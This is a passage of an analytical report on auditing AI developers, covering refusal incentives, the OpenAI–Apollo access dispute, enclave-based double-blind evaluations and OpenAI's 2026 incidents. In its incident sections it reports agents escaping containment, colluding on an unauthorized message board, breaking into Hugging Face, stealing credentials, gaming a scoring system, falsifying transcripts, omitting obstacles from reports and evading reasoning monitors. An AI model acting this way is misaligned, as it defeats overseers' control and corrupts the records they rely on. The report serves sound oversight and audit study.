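t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

If q is 0.25, the threshold is 33.3. Out of 100 developers, 25 have an innocent reason to refuse, and their scores average 50. Of the other 75, the lowest-scoring third also refuse, and their scores average 16.7. The 50 developers that refuse therefore average 33.3, and outsiders cannot tell which half have an innocent reason.

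| Chance of an innocent reason | Score below which other developers refuse | Share of all developers that refuse | Share of refusals that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 71% |

Bad developers get considerable protection even when few developers have an innocent reason to refuse. If only 1% have one, about 10% of all developers refuse. Careful developers also lose: if 25% have an innocent reason, those who refuse for that reason score 50 on average, but outsiders treat them as if they scored 33.

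An agreement can therefore make refusals more informative by allowing fewer excuses. If a precise list of exceptions cut the chance of an innocent refusal from 25% to 4%, the threshold would fall from 33.3 to 16.7. Anthropic's predefined categories help limit the excuses. "Security risks" and "intellectual property" are much broader, because nearly everything about how a company trains a frontier model could fall under one of them.

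Another remedy is to let a trusted third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, read a file that OpenAI refuses to show an assessor and announce only whether OpenAI's reason was genuine. The assessor cannot judge the reason itself because it has not seen the file, whereas METR can see what Anthropic removes from its reports and say whether the removal was justified. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, but an outsider may not trust a committee of OpenAI's own foundation as much as one with no ties to the company.

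Neither a bond nor a refusal can reveal what the developer itself does not know, such as the contents of transcripts it has never analysed. A company's newest training method may also be both its most valuable secret and its least understood source of risk, in which case even a refusal genuinely meant to protect the secret would be a sign of risk.

OpenAI could approve 95 requests out of 100 and refuse the five that were important, so readers need to know what each refused request was for. Assessors might also never request the records of an incident because they never heard of it. A list of all training runs and logged incidents, provided at the start, would help with this.

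Finally, the assessor has to be willing to complain. Transluce takes no payment, but it needs OpenAI's consent to return in 2027, so it has a reason to describe any refusal by OpenAI gently.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreements. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He said OpenAI interpreted the evaluation's scope as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

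Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

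Both accounts may be accurate, since the largest reinforcement learning run is also one part of one model's training. According to a short report, Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), another OpenAI employee said the part in question was the entire training run of the company's next frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's description unless the employee meant only the reinforcement learning stage.

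Nightingale argued in a memorandum that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little for Apollo to do its assigned checks. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo itself had written on October 1 that assessors need "persistent, deep access" to verify four claims about scheming, according to a summary beside Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

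Testing Apollo's four claims would take more than the records of a single reinforcement learning run. Those records could reveal whether that run rewarded deception, but not whether training had rewarded it in another model or at an earlier stage. They also could not establish that models had never attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the logs of what OpenAI's employees and their agents do every day. OpenAI's announcement also promised Apollo selected models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. But Apollo plans separate reports on training and on internal use, so OpenAI may intend to provide this additional material in a second stage.

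Choosing the largest run makes it harder for OpenAI to pick one it already knows is clean. Assessors can check a run's size against records of computing power, and the largest run may well produce the most capable model. But one run is a small sample. If deception appeared in only one of a company's ten major runs, and was unrelated to size, an assessor who saw a single run would have a 10% chance of seeing the one with deception.

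Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Apollo asked for the internal logs, whether OpenAI refused or postponed a decision, or what reason it gave. The argument about silence depends on these facts. Apollo could supply them in its reports, which will list the questions it could not assess, but no publication date is known.

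The complaint also shows that Apollo was willing to criticize OpenAI while still depending on it for access. The other three assessors declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not reply. They may have no complaints, or may prefer to negotiate in private.

### What assessors can learn from employees

Employees can tell an assessor which records to ask for. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may know, for example, that a team reran a failed test until it passed, when only the pass appears in the official report.

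Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorized. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The two sides must keep a record of formal conversations. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless it can verify the facts independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and an attestation makes OpenAI answerable for the statement. But the rule also gives OpenAI early warning of what Apollo has heard, and perhaps a good idea of who said it.

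These restrictions matter more because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October. It publicly defended the decision on October 9. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

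Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that remaining employees would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

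OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally keeps employment matters private. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

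The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not published the messages or described the wider breach, and the researchers may not know everything investigators found. A neutral reviewer could compare the messages with the written policy and with what managers had told Korbak to share. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish such records, but a company with a weak case could also cite privacy, so outsiders face the same problem as they do with a refused request.

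Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. Suppose 20 people at a company know that a team skipped a safety test. An assessor can talk to one in ten employees, chosen at random, and half of those who know about the skipped test would mention it. The assessor then has a 64% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal reduces the share who would mention it from half to a tenth, the chance falls to 18%. If the assessor could talk to all 20, the chance would be 88%, even with the same level of fear.

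The example assumes that each person decides independently and that the company does not choose whom the assessor meets. OpenAI does choose, so it could lower the chance further by leaving out the people who know most, or raise it by authorizing everyone who worked on the model.

Clearer rules would help both sides. Anthropic's staff know that they can share anything outside a few named categories with METR's team, so they can judge whether an answer might get them fired. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list has to trust that the company will not object when the assessor reports the conversation. If the employee stays silent, the assessor may never learn which document to request, and OpenAI would then not have to refuse the request.

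## Google DeepMind and AVERI: testing a model without exposing the test questions

OpenAI can refuse an assessor's request by citing the need to protect a secret. For some tests, a specially protected computer can now remove that reason. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, had tested one of its models on such a computer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions.

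The pilot showed that the method can work on a commercial model, although keeping the questions secret still required some trust in Google. The participants published no safety results. This kind of test also covers only the models that the developer submits.

### Why both sides have secrets

Developers keep their models' weights secret because weights are expensive to produce and dangerous if stolen. Evaluators keep their questions secret too, since a developer that had them could prepare for the test. But most evaluators send their questions through the developer's ordinary service, where the developer can read them. The questions may then end up in the training data for the next model, deliberately or by accident, which researchers call benchmark contamination.

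Suppose a model refuses 70% of dangerous requests, and an evaluator tests it with 100 of them. If the developer has trained the model to refuse 40 of those exact requests, the model refuses all 40 and about 42 of the other 60. It scores about 82%, although it is no safer against requests it was not trained on.

In the pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study that they read as finding strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to store an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator cannot verify this. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves, such as a government's questions about weapons.

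Alternatively, the developer could give the evaluator the model's weights so that the test stays secret. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

### Who took part and what they found

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it described at its release in 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests developed by the benchmarking organization MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which were held in reserve and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

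The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute had tried the same approach in 2024, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They used public material, the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

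AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to their own questions. They gave Google a confidential report and published no score, according to MINT Research. The public therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not how often Gemini gave dangerous answers. Google also had to trust AVERI's grading, because it could not see the answers.

AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Public information about the pilot comes from the participants, who all have something to gain from its success.

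### How the test works

The method relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. A test has five steps:

1. **Start the enclave.** The chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. The pilot used an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud.
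2. **Check the software.** As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the list of hashes with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed record is an attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and supplies a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
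3. **Approve the code.** Each side reads the other's code before it runs. A developer can black out secret parts if an automatic check confirms that they use only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two sets of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data out of the enclave.
4. **Send the secrets.** The attestation includes a key that the enclave has just created. Each side uses it to open an encrypted connection that only that enclave can read. The developer then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions.
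5. **Run the test.** The enclave starts only after both sides approve. It releases the result to whichever side they agreed on in advance, and then shuts down.

Two millionaires could use the same procedure to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances.

### Where the pilot still relied on trust

Trask and colleagues point out that an enclave still requires trust, because its guarantees fail if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the company that was not supposed to see the questions.

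The pilot also fell short of the design in three ways. First, Google's engineers judged it too much work to run Gemini using only public code, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the code used only approved operations. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that its hash matched the public source code. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

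Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration with a small model. For a test that could delay a valuable product, an evaluator might want to rent the enclave from a different cloud company. The developer would then have to send its weights to that company's computers, and might refuse.

Enclaves also offer limited protection against skilled attackers who can physically tamper with the machine, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on how to verify AI development. Current versions are generally impractical for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes, while the pilot's chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. For now, the method works best on smaller models, which worry auditors least.

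### What the enclave costs

Trask and colleagues say that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, but they take this figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it in the pilot. Other measurements vary widely:

- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that an H100 processed 4% to 8% less text in protected mode.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested the same combination of chips as the pilot, found losses of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another.
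- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

Even a 21% loss hardly matters for a single test, since it would raise a $1,000 computing bill to about $1,270. It would matter much more to a developer that ran its whole public service in enclaves. In the pilot, the main burden was the staff time needed to negotiate legal agreements and review code.

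### Tying a test result to the model in use

Customers need to know whether the model that passed the test is the one they are using. Trask and colleagues describe no step that compares the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. Google could have sent a different version, and AVERI could not have detected the switch by examining the weights.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that closes this gap. An enclave computes hashes of the model, the test questions and the grading code, signs a statement that links all three to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. The developer then runs its service in another enclave, which checks its model's hash against the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that the tested model produced it.

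The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclaves could not use the graphics chips that normally run AI models, so the prototype was about 100 times slower than an ordinary system. Processing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, which matches the price without an enclave. With the enclave, these prices imply about 48 times. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the multiple to as little as five, and the later measurements suggest that it could be far lower.

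The prototype also had to use a compressed version of the model, which answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. An enclave can certify that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two are equally safe.

Users of this method still have to trust the hardware manufacturer. They could repeat an audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But every extra enclave would hold a copy of the secrets, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

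### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything about its secret inputs. A developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the model with those weights produced a particular answer, and nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a problem that such proofs could expose, in which a company advertises one model but quietly serves a smaller, cheaper one.

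The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. In tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of about 30 minutes per token. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks.

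Researchers are trying to reduce these times. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers separately and needs less than 4 kilobytes for each part of a layer, but it was tested only on very small models. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, which a developer of a secret model might not accept. According to FAR.AI's summary, real-time proofs of frontier models' answers are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

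Proofs can also cover how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times of individual operations on artificial data.

These proofs do not normally hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, however fast they become, because the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof.

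| | Enclave in the Google pilot | Attestable audit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hide the weights from the evaluator? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it hide the questions from the developer? | Yes, with some trust in Google | Yes | Not normally |
| Can users check that they are getting the tested model? | No | Yes, if the service also runs in an enclave | Yes, if the developer proves each answer |
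| Whose hardware must people trust? | Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's | The enclave manufacturer's | Nobody's |
| Extra computing cost | Under 5% claimed, up to 21% measured on similar chips | About 48 times in the 2025 prototype | Minutes to prove one run of a small model |

### A claim that can be checked and one that cannot

In an invented example, a developer claims that its Model A refused at least 950 of an evaluator's 1,000 dangerous requests. It also claims that none of its 12 models would help someone make a biological weapon.

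An attestable audit can check the first claim. The enclave runs Model A on the requests and signs a statement containing the result, 962 refusals, and the hashes of the model, the requests and the grading code. If the developer later retrains the model, its hash will no longer match the one in the statement. A reader who trusts the hardware can be confident that this model got this result on this test.

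The same statement is almost no evidence for the second claim, because it would be identical whether the other 11 models were safe or dangerous. To check that claim, an auditor would need a complete list of models, which means examining computing records and interviewing staff. An enclave also cannot show whether the developer protects its weights from thieves or listens to its safety team.

Even for Model A, the value of the result depends on the questions. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 requests concerned biological weapons, and the 38 that the model failed to refuse were all among them. The model would still pass with 96%, and the attestation would be valid. Model A might also have recognized the test and behaved better than usual.

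Secret questions are harder for outsiders to judge. One remedy is for the evaluator to publish the old questions after replacing them. Anyone could then compute their hash and confirm that it matches the one in the signed statement.

A developer could also submit several versions of a model and announce only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a company, which MINT Research identifies as Meta, that privately tested 27 versions on a public leaderboard. A version that refuses 94% of dangerous requests has about a 10% chance of refusing at least 950 out of 1,000. If a developer tried 27 such versions and their results were independent, at least one would have about a 94% chance of passing. The evaluator can prevent this by publishing the result of every run.

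### What changes in the bargain over access

Enclaves weaken a common reason for refusing a test, namely that it would put the developer's weights at risk or let an outsider read its code. A developer that gives this reason now has to explain why an enclave would not be enough. Because an innocent explanation is less plausible, a refusal counts more against the developer.

Developers can still object that a test is technically infeasible. Google could truthfully say that replacing its private code was too much work, and a developer with a very large model can say that the model is too large to test this way. Engineers will probably overcome some of these obstacles, but until then outsiders may find it as hard to judge whether a test is infeasible as to judge whether secrecy prevents it.

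The developer also keeps control over what evaluators test, because it chooses the model and the date and must approve any code before it runs. An enclave would not have settled the dispute between OpenAI and Apollo, which was about how much of OpenAI's training Apollo could examine. It might help once the two sides had agreed on the scope. For example, Apollo could run a search program over OpenAI's internal transcripts and receive only the number of suspicious cases and a few short extracts. OpenAI could still leave some transcripts out of the search.

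Enclaves are also poorly suited to open-ended investigation. An auditor who finds something odd usually wants to ask a new question, but in an enclave that requires a new program, which the developer must approve. Auditors also cannot use an enclave to interview engineers.

Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that lawmakers should be ambitious in requiring deep and secure access, according to MINT Research. A regulator could go further than the Illinois law by rejecting confidentiality as an excuse whenever a test could run in an enclave, and by letting the auditor choose which models to test. If a developer has 12 models and one is dangerous, it can always submit a safe one when the choice is its own. An auditor who picks three at random has a 25% chance of including the dangerous one, if the developer has listed it.

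## OpenAI in 2026: a developer whose condition changed and was partly unknown to itself

A valid test result describes a model on the day of the test. OpenAI's condition changed several times in 2026, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would have described it for the whole year. Its leaders did not always know what condition the company was in. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took about a week to find out. In September, its monitors detected a smaller escape within 15 minutes.

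Economists who study parties whose hidden condition changes suggest checking when something goes wrong, attaching continuing promises to the deal, and inspecting at unpredictable times. These methods work less well if the developer doesn't notice its own problems, and a badly designed duty to report problems can discourage it from looking for them.

### From the Hugging Face attack to GPT-6.2

The dates up to July in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack. The later ones come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

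| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test but advise that the test can continue |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server. It makes fixes and resumes the tests |
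| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and then the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible |
| September 20 | An internal model reaches an outside chatbot during training, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
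| Late September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Training resumes after 11 days |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files.

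OpenAI detected the September incident much faster. Exame reports that a person began to review it three minutes after the monitors raised the alarm. But the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg.

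### METR's August investigation as an audit

While its own inquiry was still running, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to judge it as an audit.

The researchers took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

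OpenAI arranged the last visit after a test showed that the evidence was incomplete. It had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 of the agents' messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the team could trace only three of these to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

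OpenAI then supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. These covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where they had planned the attack. Financial auditors use the same method when they pick delivery slips and look for each sale in the accounts. Without that check, the researchers could have missed most of the attack.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it.

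Three people could not read all this material because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The researchers caught no clear lies but were not confident they would have noticed one.

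The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them while experimenting with ways to fool the scoring system. Besides the usual worry that the company would alter its records, auditors had to worry that the systems they were investigating would do so.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. They did not cover whether the attack was part of a pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The researchers could not run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

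OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the work should not be called independent, because the researchers' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The researchers acknowledge some of this pressure. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

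Access to the agents' raw reasoning went beyond the black-box testing of an AAL-1 audit, but six days is well short of the few weeks that level assumes. The researchers also did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident or judge its conduct against a standard, which is an essential part of an audit. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but very little evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards were sound by the time the report was published.

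A separate pilot review by METR and Redwood, published on October 22, looked at those safeguards more directly. The Straits Times reports that the review found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

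### California's allegations

On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with embedded assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

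No court has ruled on these claims. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the number of incidents Bonta cites, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the other orders would probably matter much more.

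OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The two sides are in effect arguing about whether OpenAI has a fixed type. Bonta blames the company's culture, and if he is right, more incidents are likely until that culture changes. OpenAI says the problem is industry-wide and that it has been working on a fix since July. The September incident partly supports both sides, because another agent got out but OpenAI noticed far sooner.

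Whether OpenAI acted knowingly may depend on whose knowledge counts. Its staff saw warning signs in May and June, but OpenAI states in its technical report that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand how significant the agents' communication was.

### When the condition changes

Suppose a developer is either sound, meaning its safeguards work, or unsound. A sound developer becomes unsound at a rate of 0.1 a month, which is roughly a 10% chance in any month. An unsound one recovers at a rate of 0.3 a month. In the long run, such a developer is sound 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 75% of the time.

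If a perfectly accurate audit finds the developer sound today, the chance that it is sound t months later is

0.75 + 0.25e^(−0.4t)

The 0.4 is the sum of the two rates. After a failed audit, the chance is 0.75 − 0.75e^(−0.4t). Both formulas approach 75% as the audit gets older.

| Months since the audit | Chance of being sound after a clean audit | Chance of being sound after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
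| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 92% | 25% |
| 3 | 83% | 52% |
| 6 | 77% | 68% |
| 12 | 75% | 74% |

A year after an audit, whatever the result, readers who rely on a yearly certificate would know little more about the developer than if there had been no audit. These rates are invented, and parts of a company may change much more slowly. If both rates were a tenth as high, a developer with a clean audit would still have a 90% chance of being sound a year later.

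A reputation loses its value in the same way. At the rates in this example, an observation loses 91% of its effect within six months. If a developer's type were fixed, as in the calculation applied to Anthropic's promises, a promise kept five years ago would be as informative as one kept yesterday.

Change also makes it harder to sort developers by having them choose between posting a bond and paying for constant inspection. Suppose a developer with a bond forfeits an average of $1 million for each month it is unsound. If conditions never changed, a year under the bond would cost a sound developer nothing and an unsound one $12 million. If a year of inspection cost something between those amounts, the sound developer would choose the bond and the unsound one would choose inspection.

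At the rates above, a developer that is sound when it signs will be unsound for an average of 2.4 months of the year, compared with 4.9 months for one that is unsound when it signs. The inspection fee separates the two only if it is between $2.4 million and $4.9 million. A regulator that did not know the rates could easily set the fee outside that range, and both developers would then make the same choice.

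Shorter contracts help. If developers chose again every month, the bond would cost the sound developer about $44,000 and the unsound one about $868,000, so a wide range of fees would separate them. But the regulator would have to make the offer 12 times a year and verify any breaches quickly.

Even when the choice reveals little, the bond gives the developer a reason to take care after signing. Suppose better monitoring halved the rate at which the developer became unsound, from 0.1 to 0.05. In the long run it would be unsound about 14% of the time instead of 25%, and it would forfeit about $1.3 million less a year. It would pay for the monitoring if that cost less than $1.3 million a year, even if it did not know its own condition.

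### When the developer does not know

A developer chooses a contract based on what it believes when it signs. By July 10, OpenAI had fixed the problems it found after the outage and resumed its tests. If a regulator had that day offered it a choice between a bond and constant inspection, its executives might well have taken the bond in good faith, even though the company's agents were already sharing stolen Hugging Face credentials.

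The answer might also have depended on whom the regulator asked. Some employees knew that agents had been communicating without permission, but this information had not reached the leaders who needed it. A contract could require a statement from the people who monitor the models as well as from executives. This would reveal more of what the company knows, but not problems that no employee has noticed.

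A reputation based on known incidents has a similar weakness, because a developer can look careful if no one, including the developer, notices what its systems do. OpenAI pieced together the July attack partly by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company with weaker security monitoring, that company might never have announced anything.

A certificate based on a developer's statements repeats the developer's mistakes, so auditors need to run experiments as well as conduct interviews and read documents. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If an auditor had asked OpenAI to list its weaknesses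 a month earlier, even an honest answer would have left out these flaws.

OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That result is reassuring about the agents OpenAI used, but it is weaker evidence about a more capable model. Exame reports that OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

### When the condition differs across the company

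OpenAI could also be sound in one part of its business and unsound in another. The July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which ran without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI maintains that those protections would have detected the attack. If so, its public service was sounder than its research systems at the time.

Models released together can differ too. GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI systems, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of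 its reasoning.

A single bond for the whole company would hide these differences. A developer with nine sound systems and one dangerous one might choose the bond because the average risk across its systems was low. Separate bonds for research systems and public products would reveal more, although the developer could then move risky work to whichever category had the smaller bond.

Reputations also spread too easily from one part of a company to another. Millions of people can form an opinion of a chatbot's behaviour, but their experience is hardly relevant to whether the company can contain an unreleased model.

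A certificate can avoid this problem by naming the systems and practices it covers. Suppose a company has ten systems, each with an independent 97% chance of being sound. A certificate that one of them is sound would have a 97% chance of being right, but a certificate that all ten are sound would have only a 74% chance.

### Checking after bad news

Continuous inspection would work for a developer whose condition changes, but it is expensive. Robert Townsend studied a cheaper approach in his 1979 paper *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In his model, one party sees how a project turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for a check.

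Suppose a borrower owes 110. Its project earns either 150 or 60, and checking which costs the lender 5. The lender can agree not to check if the borrower pays in full. If the borrower claims to have earned only 60, the lender checks and takes whatever it finds, up to 110. A borrower that earned 150 gains nothing by lying, because the check would expose it. If one project in ten does badly, the lender spends an average of 0.5 per loan on checks, instead of the 5 it would spend if it checked every loan.

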